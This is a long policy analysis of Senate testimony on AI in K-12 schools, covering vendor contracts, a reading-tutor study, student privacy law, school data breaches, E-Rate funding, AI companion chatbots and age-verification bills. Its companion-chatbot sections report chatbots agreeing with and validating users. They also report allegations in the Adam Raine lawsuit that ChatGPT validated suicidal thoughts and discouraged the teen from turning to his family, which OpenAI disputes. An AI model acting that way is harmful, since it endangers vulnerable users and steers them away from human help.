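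Contracts like the invented one are still rare. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Our Impact* counts 46 completed in 2025, worth $28 million, with 42% of the money contingent on results. The center, a nonprofit that promotes the practice, reports that vendors achieved 56% of the contracted outcomes. If payment fell in proportion, districts kept about $5 million they would have spent under ordinary contracts of the same size.

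Lu, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) warn in *What's in a Contract?* that badly designed incentives can lead vendors to serve the students who are easiest to help, or to game the measure. The center's standards are meant to prevent this by requiring the contract to define in advance which students will take part, often with a cutoff score. Choosing the measure is harder. Many districts in the first group to try these contracts for educational technology struggled to select a test, and the lack of public prices made a fair payment hard to set, according to Digital Promise's *New Report* (2026).

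Vendors reasonably worry that a district's failures will cost them money, for instance when a trained teacher leaves and the replacement needs time to learn the software (Klein, 2026, *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?*). Many contracts therefore give the district duties too, such as getting students to their sessions. FutureEd reports that some districts absorbed costs when they failed to do so, while some vendors lost money, so Mote is only partly right that these contracts shift financial risk away from taxpayers.

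### The Duval County reading study

The strongest result Mote offered for any AI product came from Duval County, where the district had an outcomes-based contract for an AI reading tutor. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting says the vendor was Amira. WestEd, a nonprofit research organization, evaluated the program for the center.

*Cultivating a Culture of Continuous Improvement through Outcomes Based Contracting*, by Lenthe, Jackson and Gazdick, reports that the study covered 2,000 students in grades 2 to 4 at 22 schools during the 2024-25 school year. All had scored below proficient on the previous spring's state test. Students were meant to spend 30 minutes a week with the tutor for 25 weeks, 12.5 hours in total, and 73.8% completed at least three quarters of that time.

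The district offered the tutor to students who scored below a cutoff. WestEd used regression discontinuity, comparing students just below the cutoff with those just above it, who didn't get the tutor. A difference of a point or two on a test is partly luck, so the two groups should otherwise be nearly identical, and a sudden jump in later results at the cutoff probably comes from the tutor. This is much better evidence than a before-and-after count, but it reveals little about students far below the cutoff, who need the most help.

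Second graders whom the district assigned to the tutor were 28 percentage points more likely to reach proficiency on the end-of-year reading test. That is a very large effect for about ten hours of using the software. The researchers found no effect in the older grades, although those students used the tutor about as much.

Mote deserves credit for reporting both halves of this result, but her explanation for the difference, "developmental readiness", is a guess. The tutor may instead suit the reading skills that schools teach in second grade, or the tests may differ between grades. The presentation also includes no margin of error for the 28 points. Second graders near the cutoff are only a fraction of the 2,000 students, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

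Mote also told the senators that, according to Stanford researchers, there are no high-quality causal studies of student AI use in American K-12 schools, but the Duval study looks like one. The Stanford review came out in March 2026, before WestEd's final report, which may explain the discrepancy. Mote cited both the review and the Duval result in her testimony without reconciling them.

WestEd published that final report in August, seven weeks after the hearing. Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026) examined eight districts in California, Florida, Mississippi and Texas, and found large gains where programs had a clear target group and ran for their intended length. According to FutureEd, however, the researchers had hoped to evaluate ten programs but could test only four with the cutoff method. Three showed gains, and the fourth had lasted about two months instead of most of a school year.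 In other programs, schools had weakened the comparison, for example by filling empty tutoring places with higher-achieving students.

None of this shows that paying for results made students learn more. Each district also received about $80,000 worth of coaching from the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting, and the coaching alone might have led schools to watch attendance more closely. The center's *Third-party Evaluation Finds Outcomes Based Contracts Can Improve Student Outcomes* (2026) concedes that the evaluation cannot separate the contract's effect from the program's. To do that, researchers would need to include districts that used the same tutor and coaching under an ordinary contract.

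The Duval result supports buying that reading tutor for second graders who score just below the cutoff, but it gives no reason to buy it for fourth graders. A rule that approved or rejected the product for all grades would not account for this difference.

### The waterfall proposal

Mote's buying advice would not stop a student from opening a chatbot at home, or on a school laptop if the district allows it. She also proposed a "waterfall" of federal safety rules for the products themselves, with requirements that ease as the risk falls. Open-ended consumer platforms and chatbots that simulate human relationships, including AI companions, would be at the top and face strict safety and privacy controls. Tools built for instruction would have lighter requirements. Narrow aids, such as software that produces speech for a student who has difficulty speaking or annotates text for one with dyslexia,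 would be near the bottom, with simple standards that protect student data.

Her reason is that if a dyslexia aid faced the same rules as a public chatbot, the cost of compliance would fall hardest on rural and poor urban districts. A poor district might drop the tool because of paperwork that a wealthy one could handle, and students in poor districts are more likely to depend on what their school provides.

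This is a good argument for proportionate rules, although Mote gave no estimate of the costs. How strong it is also depends on who has to comply. A law that required each district to audit every tool would hurt small districts badly. If the law instead required vendors to pass one national review, a district might only have to check a list, though it would face higher prices or fewer products.

The proposal is hardest to apply to general-purpose tools. The same chatbot can read a chapter aloud to a student with dyslexia, coach another through an essay and act as a third student's confidant. Mote doesn't say in the testimony whether regulators should classify the product, the use or the version a school has set up.

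Each way of classifying AI tools has a drawback. If regulators classify the product, a chatbot faces the strictest rules even when a teacher only uses it to draft a quiz, while a tutor built on the same model faces lighter ones. If they classify the use, someone has to know what students are doing with the product, and Delaware found that schools often use products differently from how vendors describe them. If they rely on the vendor's stated purpose, every vendor will claim an educational one.

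Classifying the version that students can use seems the most workable. A regulator could ask whether a student can start a conversation on any subject, whether the system remembers personal details and whether it plays a character. A reading aid with none of these features would stay among the least regulated products, even if a powerful general model produced its voice. Vendors would have to report new features, because a single update could move a product into a stricter category.

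Some tools would be difficult cases under any of these rules. Mote lists "specialized conversational chatbots for autism spectrum disorder" among the valuable aids for students with disabilities. But such a chatbot may have to simulate a human relationship to help an autistic teenager practice conversation, which would put it in the category she wants to control most strictly.

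## Student data, school cyberattacks and internet funding

When a student asks the hypothetical algebra tutor for help, its maker collects personal information as well as the student's wrong answer. The company probably already has the student's name, grade and teacher from the school account. The student types messages, may upload a photo of a worksheet, and may explain that the homework is late because a parent is ill. The software logs each session and estimates which skills the student lacks. A reading tutor that listens to children read aloud may also record their voices.

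Each message goes to at least two companies, because the tutor runs on a larger firm's chatbot. The tutor's maker forwards the message to the larger firm, whose model writes the reply, and usually stores the conversation so that the teacher can read it later. The larger firm may also keep a copy for a while to look for misuse. The model learns from the conversation only if one of the companies later adds it to training data, and deleting the chat after that won't reliably remove what the model has learned.

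A school contract can forbid training on students' messages, set a date for deletion and require the company to report a breach. But the district signs only with the tutor's maker, so the ban on training works only if that company has the same promise from the larger firm. A student who opens a chatbot at home accepts public terms that the company wrote and can change. Mote told the senators that such terms let companies use children's data to train future models. Some chatbots have a setting that lets users refuse, but students have to know it exists.

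Mote also said that school contracts "ensure" strict compliance with privacy law, which is too strong. A district can enforce a contract only if it learns that the company has broken it. The Delaware school systems that could not see whether or how AI products processed student data would have had trouble detecting a violation. According to Clever's *Cybersecure 2026 Report* (2026), only 11% of US districts have a formal process for vetting how educational software uses AI.

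### What the two federal laws cover

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents rights over education records, which are records about a student kept by a school or someone acting for it. Parents can inspect the records, ask for corrections and, in many cases, stop the school from sharing them. These rights pass to the student at 18. An exception lets a school give records to a vendor without asking parents. The vendor must be doing work that school staff would otherwise do, the school must control how the vendor handles the records, and the vendor may use them only for that work.

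FERPA applies to schools that take federal education money, and schools that violate it can ultimately lose that money. Parents can't sue under it. The law also allows wider use of records once nobody can identify the student from them. The tutor's maker could therefore remove the names from its algebra chats and train a model on them, unless the contract forbids it. But a chat may still identify a student who has described a parent's illness, even without the name.

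The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers companies that run websites or apps aimed at children under 13, or that know they are collecting personal information from a child that young. These companies must notify parents, get their verifiable consent before collecting the data, and let them review and delete it. The law does not apply to schools themselves, as Law360's *Schools Can Give COPPA Consent For Kids Amid Pandemic* points out.

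The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended its detailed requirements in the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. Dupree and Bates (2026), in *COPPA’s Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*, list the main changes:

- A company needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to a third party for a purpose that isn't integral to the service. Training AI models is not integral.
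- It must publish a retention policy with a deadline for deletion, and it can't keep the data indefinitely.
- It must have a written security program, assess its risks every year, and get written assurances from other companies that receive the data.
- Voiceprints and faceprints now count as personal information, which matters for a reading tutor that analyzes children's voices.

A violation can cost up to $53,088. The rule on AI training applies only to disclosure to third parties. A company that trains its own model on its users' chats would fall under the ordinary consent requirements.

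A district can still consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education, K-12 Dive reported. *FTC Announces Crack Down on COPPA Violations by Ed Tech Companies* explains that this limit comes from FTC guidance and FERPA, not the COPPA statute or rule. The FTC had proposed adding school consent and a definition of "school-authorized education purpose" to the amended rule. It dropped both for the time being because the Education Department was planning changes to its FERPA regulations that might conflict with them. Because the rule doesn't define an educational purpose, a vendor that uses fourth graders' chats to improve its tutor can argue that this use is educational.

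Neither law covers a fifteen-year-old who uses a personal chatbot account to write about her depression. FERPA doesn't apply because she gave the company the text herself, and COPPA stopped protecting her when she turned 13. Her only protections are the company's terms, general consumer protection law and whatever her state has enacted.

| Situation | FERPA | COPPA |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth grader uses the tutor under a school contract | Applies | Applies, but the school may consent for parents |
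| A ninth grader uses the tutor under the same contract | Applies | Doesn't apply from age 13 |
| A ten-year-old uses a personal account | Doesn't apply | Applies if the service is aimed at children or the company knows the child's age |
| A fifteen-year-old uses a personal account | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| A teacher pastes students' grades into a personal account | Applies to the school, not the chatbot company | Doesn't apply, because the data doesn't come from a child |

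The ten-year-old may also go unprotected in practice. A general-purpose chatbot isn't aimed at children, so the law applies only if the company knows that a user is a child, and it may not know if the child enters a false birth date. In February 2026, the FTC tried to encourage age checks by saying it would not penalize companies for collecting data solely to verify age, if they delete it afterward and meet other conditions.

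A bill known as COPPA 2.0 would narrow the gap for teenagers. It would extend COPPA to everyone under 17, ban advertising targeted at them, and require companies to get consent from users aged 13 to 16 before collecting their data, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026). The Senate passed the bill unanimously on March 5, 2026, but Congress was still debating it in August, according to Clym's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026). The ban on targeted advertising would probably protect teenagers more than the consent requirement, since a teenager who wants help with an essay will usually consent.

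### The PowerSchool and Canvas breaches

Privacy law and contracts limit what a company may do with student data, but they don't prevent its theft. The two breaches that came up around the hearing both hit companies that supply software to schools under contract. By Mote's distinction, that software was purpose-built. Neither attack was on an AI product, but schools that add AI tools give more companies copies of their students' data.

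PowerSchool makes the most commonly used student information system in American schools. These systems hold records such as grades and addresses. According to *What Schools Should Know About the PowerSchool Data Breach* (Peetz Stephens, 2025), an intruder broke in on December 28, 2024. The intruder entered a customer support portal with stolen login details, then used a maintenance tool meant for PowerSchool's engineers to export whole tables of student and teacher data. BeyondMachines' *PowerSchool reports data breach exposes student teacher data* lists Social Security numbers, medical information and grades among the exposed data.

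Blunt Rochester told the hearing that the PowerSchool breach had exposed the information of 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers. Those numbers come from the attacker's extortion demand, according to Tom's Guide's *More than 70 million students and teachers had their personal data stolen*, and include Canadian school districts. BeyondMachines reported that PowerSchool had not disclosed its own figure.

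The claim may still be roughly right. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security reports in *Critical Support for Navigating the PowerSchool Breach* that the breach affected up to 60 million students and 10 million educators, though this may not be an independent count. Sixty-two million is more than the roughly 55 million children now in American K-12 schools, probably because the databases also held records of former students. COPPA's new ban on indefinite retention would do little to prevent schools' vendors from keeping such records, because it covers information that companies collect online from children, and school staff enter much of the data in a student information system.

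A more recent attack hit Canvas, the Instructure platform that schools and universities use for assignments, grades and messages. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *ShinyHunters Hit Instructure Downs Canvas Learning Management System* (2026) reports that the attackers got in on April 29, 2026. Instructure notified customers on May 1 and described the situation as "contained" by the next day, according to the law firm Reed Smith. On May 3, a ransom letter from the criminal group ShinyHunters appeared online with a deadline of May 6. Instructure found more unauthorized activity on May 7 and took Canvas offline while many colleges were holding final exams.

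Instructure confirmed that the incident involved names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages. The stolen data did not include passwords, birth dates or financial information, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. ShinyHunters claimed that the breach affected 275 million people at nearly 9,000 schools, but Instructure had not verified that figure when Ticong (2026) reported on the attack in *Canvas Breach May Put 275M Users, 9,000 Schools at Risk*. Reed Smith cites a news report from the next day that the group had taken 231 million unique email addresses.

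SecureWorld's *ShinyHunters Hits Canvas Again* (2026) puts the platform's active users at more than 30 million, about a ninth of the number claimed. Old accounts could explain much of the difference, and some people have more than one address. The claimed number of institutions is easier to believe, because Instructure has about 8,800 customers. But those customers include universities around the world, so none of these figures shows how many American schoolchildren were affected.

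The messages may be the worst loss, because students write to teachers about illness and trouble at home, as they might to an AI tutor. Resetting a password can protect an account after a breach, but there is no similar fix for private messages that have been exposed.

### Where the 52% comes from

Blunt Rochester also said that 52% of US school districts had a cybersecurity incident in 2025. The number comes from Clever, which sells login and security services to schools and surveyed more than 500 district administrators and technology staff in the last quarter of 2025. The equivalent figures were 36% for 2024 and 31% for 2023.

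Clever sells security, so it has an interest in alarming numbers, but the bigger problem is what its survey counted. Phishing, or tricking people into revealing information, accounted for 74% of reported incidents. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, made up 15%. Breaches at vendors rose from 4% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. One attack on a vendor like PowerSchool can lead thousands of districts to answer yes, so part of the increase may reflect a few very large breaches. Clever also doesn't explain how it chose its respondents, or whether several came from the same district.

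THE Journal (2025) reported a much higher figure from a Center for Internet Security study, in which 82% of participating K-12 organizations had experienced cyber incidents over 18 months. Clever found 31% and 36% in years that overlapped with that period. Differences in how incidents were defined, how long a period was covered and who responded could easily explain the gap. Incidents are clearly common, but the 52% is not a reliable national rate.

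### The cybersecurity pilot

Mote asked Congress to expand what she called the E-Rate cybersecurity pilot, to give schools predictable money for network defense, advanced firewalls and protection for individual devices. She said 65% of districts have no dedicated cybersecurity budget, though her footnote cites a 2023 survey.

The FCC set up the pilot in 2024 with $200 million for three years, separate from the main E-Rate budget. Schools and libraries applied for about $3.7 billion, more than 18 times the money available, and the FCC chose just over 700 participants. Mote did not say how large an expanded program should be.

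More money would help districts add stronger login checks, which can limit the damage from phishing, and better laptop protection, which can stop some ransomware. But a district's firewall could not have stopped the thefts at PowerSchool or Instructure, because the data was on the companies' systems. In Clever's report, Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that a district with one technology employee shouldn't have to judge the security of a billion-dollar company. The same report describes a stricter approach in North Carolina, which requires vendors to meet SOC 2, a standard that independent auditors check. That puts the cost on the companies holding the data and would complement the pilot well.

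### The FCC's review of E-Rate

E-Rate pays part of schools' and libraries' bills for internet service and for equipment such as Wi-Fi routers. The discount depends on how many students qualify for subsidized lunches and on whether a school is urban or rural. The money comes from charges on telecommunications companies, so Congress doesn't vote on it each year as it does on education grants.

Mote put the program at $3 billion a year, according to K-12 Dive. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr put it at around $2.5 billion in THE Journal's *FCC to Conduct 'Top-to-Bottom' Review of E-Rate Program* (2026). Neenan's *Pallone Joins Senate Dems in Opposition to E-Rate Cuts* (2026) reported about $2 billion. Even the lowest estimate is roughly 30 times the pilot's average annual budget.

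Mote wanted Congress to protect E-Rate because many students have no good alternative to their school's internet connection. She cited a 2020 analysis in which more than 36% of rural households, and about one in three Black and Latino households, lacked high-speed internet or a computer. She also said the program helps schools filter and monitor content. Federal law requires schools that take E-Rate money for internet service to use filters, but the FCC's summary of what the program pays for doesn't list filters.

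Carr announced the review shortly before the hearing, and the FCC formally opened it on June 25, nine days after the hearing. In its notice, the FCC asks whether it should limit or end E-Rate, on the grounds that nearly all schools now have broadband. It also asks how to limit children's screen time on networks the program supports, although it says AI chatbots aren't the notice's focus.

The argument that E-Rate has done its job is weak because a school that loses its discount must still pay for internet service every month, even though its cables are already installed. The notice itself cites data showing that only 74% of districts had reached a target of one gigabit per second for every 1,000 students.

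It is also unclear whether the FCC can legally end the program. A coalition that includes library and school superintendents' associations argues that an agency can't abolish E-Rate because Congress created it by law. The FCC replied that, even if this is true, it might still be able to narrow the support. Former commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth questioned whether the law allows discounts to vary by poverty and location. If the FCC decided that it doesn't, the program could survive, but the schools Mote was most worried about could lose their larger discounts.

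The comment period opened in mid-August. Early commenters warned of staff cuts and lost cybersecurity protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC’s E-Rate Proposal Draws Early Pushback from Schools, Libraries* (2026). By October, hundreds of school districts and libraries had defended the program, many warning of gaps in local budgets that they could not fill, Teale reported in *Schools, libraries say E-Rate’s ‘ongoing’ work should continue* (2026). The reply period ended in mid-November. Neenan reported on November 16 that the FCC was still reviewing E-Rate and that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Commerce Committee, had joined Senate Democrats in opposing cuts.

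## Chatbots that act as students' friends

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used to simulate friendship or another personal relationship. Some companies, such as Replika, sell companionship, but people can also use general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions, which complicates both the research and the law. A student may tell a chatbot that she feels worthless, especially if it seems like a friend, even if she would hesitate to give a website her full name. Mote put chatbots that simulate relationships in the strictest category of her waterfall proposal.

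### How attachment forms

A fifteen-year-old who can't sleep after quarreling with her best friend can get a reply from a chatbot at two in the morning, when her friends and the school counselor are in bed. The chatbot has only her account of the quarrel and tends to agree with users, so it will probably tell her she was right. Its reply sounds sympathetic because the model has learned from human writing which words usually follow a message like hers. Many products also save details from past chats and add them to the text the model processes before its next reply, so the following night the chatbot can ask whether the friend has apologized.

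Each time a student confides in a chatbot, it becomes easier to do so again, and the software has more to bring up later. A real friend might side with the other person in a quarrel or want to talk about their own day. Mote argued that young people need practice dealing with conflict and other people's needs, and that an AI companion lets them skip that practice.

She considers adolescents especially vulnerable because their prefrontal cortex, which helps control impulses and judge consequences, is still developing. She also thinks they readily treat chatbots as human and mistake programmed empathy for real empathy.

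Scientists have good evidence that the brain keeps developing through adolescence, but much less evidence that this makes teenagers unusually prone to bond with chatbots. One of the two papers Mote cited concerns early childhood education. The other analyzes Reddit posts in which teenagers described their overreliance on chatbot companions. Such posts can show what dependence feels like, but not how common it is or whether adults are less susceptible.

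Many adults form these bonds too. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with AI models. About a third of that group, or 9% of all adult internet users, considered the AI a friend. These findings weaken the idea that attachment is mainly a problem of immature brains, but Mote could still be right, since the same habit could do more harm at 14 than at 40.

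Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, recommends teaching students that AI companions are designed to "create an emotional attachment", according to Government Technology. It also suggests training school staff to notice students who talk about a companion as a real friend or become distressed when it is unavailable.

### How many students confide in chatbots

Mote told the senators that 60% of US schools had reported students confiding in chatbots rather than teachers or parents, and that 45% had reported students forming emotional attachments to AI companions. Both numbers come from Linewize, which surveyed school staff. EMARKETER's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students* attributes the 60% to educators and the 45% to school leaders. An assistant principal who knew of one attached student among a thousand could answer yes, so the results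 reveal little about how many students are affected.

Linewize also sells software that monitors students' online activity and alerts schools to those at risk, so it benefits when schools worry about hidden distress. Its own *How Students Are Really Using AI Tools* gives a much lower figure for students, estimating that 15% used character-based chatbots for companionship in 2024.

Teenagers themselves report similarly modest use. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. If the 12% is right, a high school of 1,000 students would have about 120 who had sought emotional support or advice this way, enough for most staff to have heard of a case. Pew's figure is therefore compatible with Linewize's 60%.

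In the Center for Democracy & Technology survey that Mote used for her figures on AI use, 19% of high school students said that they or a friend had used AI to have a romantic relationship (Landymore, *An Astonishing Proportion of High Schoolers Have Had a "Romantic Relationship" With an AI*). The share of students in such relationships is probably far below 19%, because one student with ten friends who know about the relationship could produce eleven yes answers.

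The same survey found that students who reported more uses of AI at their school were more likely to know someone who considered AI a friend or romantic partner, according to Newser's *High-School Kids Are Dating AI Now*. School use might encourage personal use, but students interested in AI may notice more of both.

Confiding in a chatbot doesn't always replace talking to an adult. EdSurge's *Students’ AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (2025) describes Alongside, a chatbot for students. By its maker's own count, 41% of the students using it chose to share a summary of their chats and goals with a school counselor. Some of them might have gone to the counselor anyway, but the figure shows that a chatbot can direct students toward human help. Few makers of consumer companions have a commercial reason to design theirs that way.

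Some students also have reasons to avoid adults at first. Vilcarino (2026) reports in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* that many young people turn to chatbots after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones. A rule that simply ended those conversations could leave some young people with nobody to ask.

### Whether companions make people lonely

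In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a much larger survey. One in three respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that the survey covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In 14 of those countries, Gallup used online samples not drawn at random from the population. Many respondents were too old for high school, and young people in the United States, Canada and Britain were the least interested in AI. The 33% is therefore a poor estimate for American students.

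Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell why AI companionship and loneliness went together. Lonely people may look for company from a chatbot, or time with a chatbot may crowd out friends. Something else could also cause both. An invented group of 1,000 students shows how that could happen even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone:

| Students | Number | Use a companion | Lonely, users | Lonely, non-users |
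|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trusted adult | 200 | 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| A trusted adult | 800 | 200 | 40 of 200 | 120 of 600 |
| All students | 1,000 | 300 | 100 of 300 (33%) | 180 of 700 (26%) |

Among students with a trusted adult, users and non-users of companion chatbots are equally lonely, and the same is true among students without one. Users look lonelier overall only because students without a trusted adult are more likely both to use a companion chatbot and to be lonely. Researchers can adjust for such differences if they measure them, but they will miss some.

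Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a research summary on an app maker's website, describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later use. In short experiments, however, a session with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A chatbot could plausibly have both effects, by comforting someone at first and making it feel less urgent to call a friend later.

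An experiment on ordinary AI use provides stronger causal evidence. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. Because assignment was random, existing loneliness can't easily explain the result, though participants knew they were abstaining and may have made an effort to see people.

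Most of them had used AI mainly for productivity, not company. Some said they had asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If students behave similarly, a homework chatbot could reduce their contact with classmates even if it isn't designed to act as a friend, and a ban on companion chatbots would not address that.

### The Adam Raine case

Mote said consumer AI models have validated thoughts of self-harm, discouraged users from seeking human help and "directly contributed" to crises, citing the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine as an example. She presented this account of his death as fact, but it is his family's allegation, and OpenAI disputes it.

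Adam Raine, of California, died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. According to their complaint, the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help write a suicide note. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing the model to market with features that fostered dependence.

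In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had been having suicidal thoughts before he used the product and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The company also said he had broken its terms, which required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing safety measures. The case had not gone to trial by the end of 2025.

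Adam's case matters for how lawmakers write rules because he was using a general-purpose assistant, which a law limited to products marketed as companions would not have covered. One case can't show how often chatbots endanger students, whatever the court decides.

### The GUARD Act

The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025. Two of the senators who questioned Mote, Murphy and Kaine, are among its sponsors, according to U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026).

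The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 at the end of April 2026, Northwestern University's Medill reported. The bill then went to the Senate floor, according to *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), published by Britt's office. The full Senate appears not to have voted on it by early December.

Medill described the bill as requiring every chatbot to verify users' ages. The committee's amended text, which the U.S. Congress published in May, limits that duty to AI companions. It defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by expressing lasting affection, engaging with a user's emotional disclosures, or keeping up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, character or social entity.

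A company with such a product would have to do the following:

- Require an account from every user, freeze existing accounts on the day the law takes effect, and restore them only after verifying that the user is an adult.
- Check new users in the same way and recheck all users periodically. A birth date that the user types in would not be enough.
- Block anyone the check identifies as a minor.

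The age checks could use government identification, age information from a bank, phone or app-store account already verified with identification, or another commercially reasonable method. All consumer chatbots, not only companions, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are AI, and could not pose as therapists or other licensed professionals.

The penalty could reach $250,000 for each violation. The bill would also make it a crime, with fines up to the same amount, to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that draws minors into sexual conversations or urges them toward suicide or violence.

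The definition probably covers ChatGPT when a student tells it about her depression and it responds as a confidant. If so, OpenAI could verify every user or train the model to avoid emotional conversations. Training the model to avoid them would be cheaper, but a student in trouble could get a cold reply.

The ban doesn't seem to cover most school products, because the bill applies to companies that make chatbots publicly available to consumers. It also exempts chatbots that can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose, which might include the hypothetical algebra tutor. But the chatbots for autistic teenagers that Mote values could fall under the ban if companies offer them directly to consumers.

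Two other senators, Andy Kim and Jon Husted, have proposed a less drastic bill that would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or have romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The bill would leave teenagers some access, but someone would have to test how chatbots behave over months of conversation.

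### California's laws

California has gone further than Congress. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. The law doesn't require age checks, so a minor who gives a false birth date may not get these protections, as with COPPA.

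On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed new laws on children's use of social media and AI chatbots, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the laws include limits on chatbot sessions. A limit should interrupt a long night of confiding in a chatbot better than a reminder that a teenager can dismiss. But it depends on knowing which users are children, and a student can still open a different chatbot.

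Technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot laws to exempt some of their key products, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. Exempting general assistants would leave a serious gap, given how many students already use them. Congress could also weaken California's laws. The GUARD Act would leave equally protective state laws in place, but a separate draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

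### Checking ages without collecting identities

To keep minors out, a company has to check adults as well. If a companion app had a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its face scan classified 95% of each group correctly, it would let in 5,000 minors and turn away 45,000 adults. Those adults would then have to prove their age some other way, probably with identification. A stricter setting would catch more minors but send more adults to the second check.

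Collecting those documents gives thieves a new target. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on an outside vendor might have exposed ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted for age-related appeals. A stolen license linked to a companion account would be worse, because it could connect a person's name to their most private conversations.

The GUARD Act would require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, and not sell or share it. They could keep the data for as long as they reasonably needed it to comply with the law. Because the bill also requires periodic rechecks, a company might argue that it needs to keep the documents for years.

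Mote wants federally funded researchers to develop standards for age checks that protect privacy, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. A bank or licensing office would verify a person's birth date once and store a digitally signed credential on the person's phone. When a chatbot company asked whether the user was 18 or over, the phone would generate a mathematical proof that it held a valid credential with an early enough birth date. The company could confirm the proof but would learn only that the user was 18 or over, not their name or birth date.

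This would solve much of the data problem for the chatbot company, though the bank or licensing office would still hold the birth date. It would not stop a teenager from borrowing a parent's unlocked phone. A face scan at each login might prevent that, but Mote wants to avoid biometric surveillance. Adults without accepted identification could also lose access. She proposed the method mainly for keeping children off adult-content sites, but it would work the same way for companion chatbots.

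California uses a simpler kind of age band in AB 1043, a 2025 law due to take effect in January 2027. The company behind a phone's or computer's operating system must ask for the user's age during setup and then send apps one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The bracket reveals little about the user, but it relies on the age that a parent or other account holder enters. This signal would not satisfy the GUARD Act, which requires age information from an operating system to come from verified identification.

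In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the think tank analyst Alex Ambrose rejects age verification and blanket bans as failed ideas from social media regulation. Ambrose recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead. Parental controls don't require collecting identification from millions of adults, but they do less for a student whose parents don't use them, or who confides in a chatbot because of trouble at home. Safeguards such as a good response to suicidal messages could protect that student without an age check, if companies applied them to everyone.

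## Protecting human judgment: what AI use does to thinking

Marten wanted policymakers to preserve "human relationships and human judgment" while recognizing what AI can do, Vilcarino reported. At the hearing, preserving human judgment meant that students should learn to reason for themselves and that teachers should keep deciding how to teach a child and how to assess students' work. Marten told Senator Chris Murphy that she wanted students to be able to "design and defend their point of view", according to the transcript from Murphy's office. She also said, "The teacher teaches the child," according to Whiteboard Advisors.

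Jones said that among people who start using AI, "there's a tendency to trust everything that it spits out", a warning that applies to both groups. News Radio KOTA, which quoted him, noted that a teacher can safely let AI mark spelling or multiplication, but that using it to grade a term paper or creative writing could cause trouble.

Tuberville asked what is known about the long-term effects of AI use on thinking. Mote answered that there are no causal studies of its effects on long-term social or cognitive development, and there were still none in November 2026. Researchers know more about its effects over minutes, weeks or a semester, and Mote relied heavily on that work.

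### The Wharton experiments

The term "cognitive surrender" comes from Shaw and Nave, two researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) uses it to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem.

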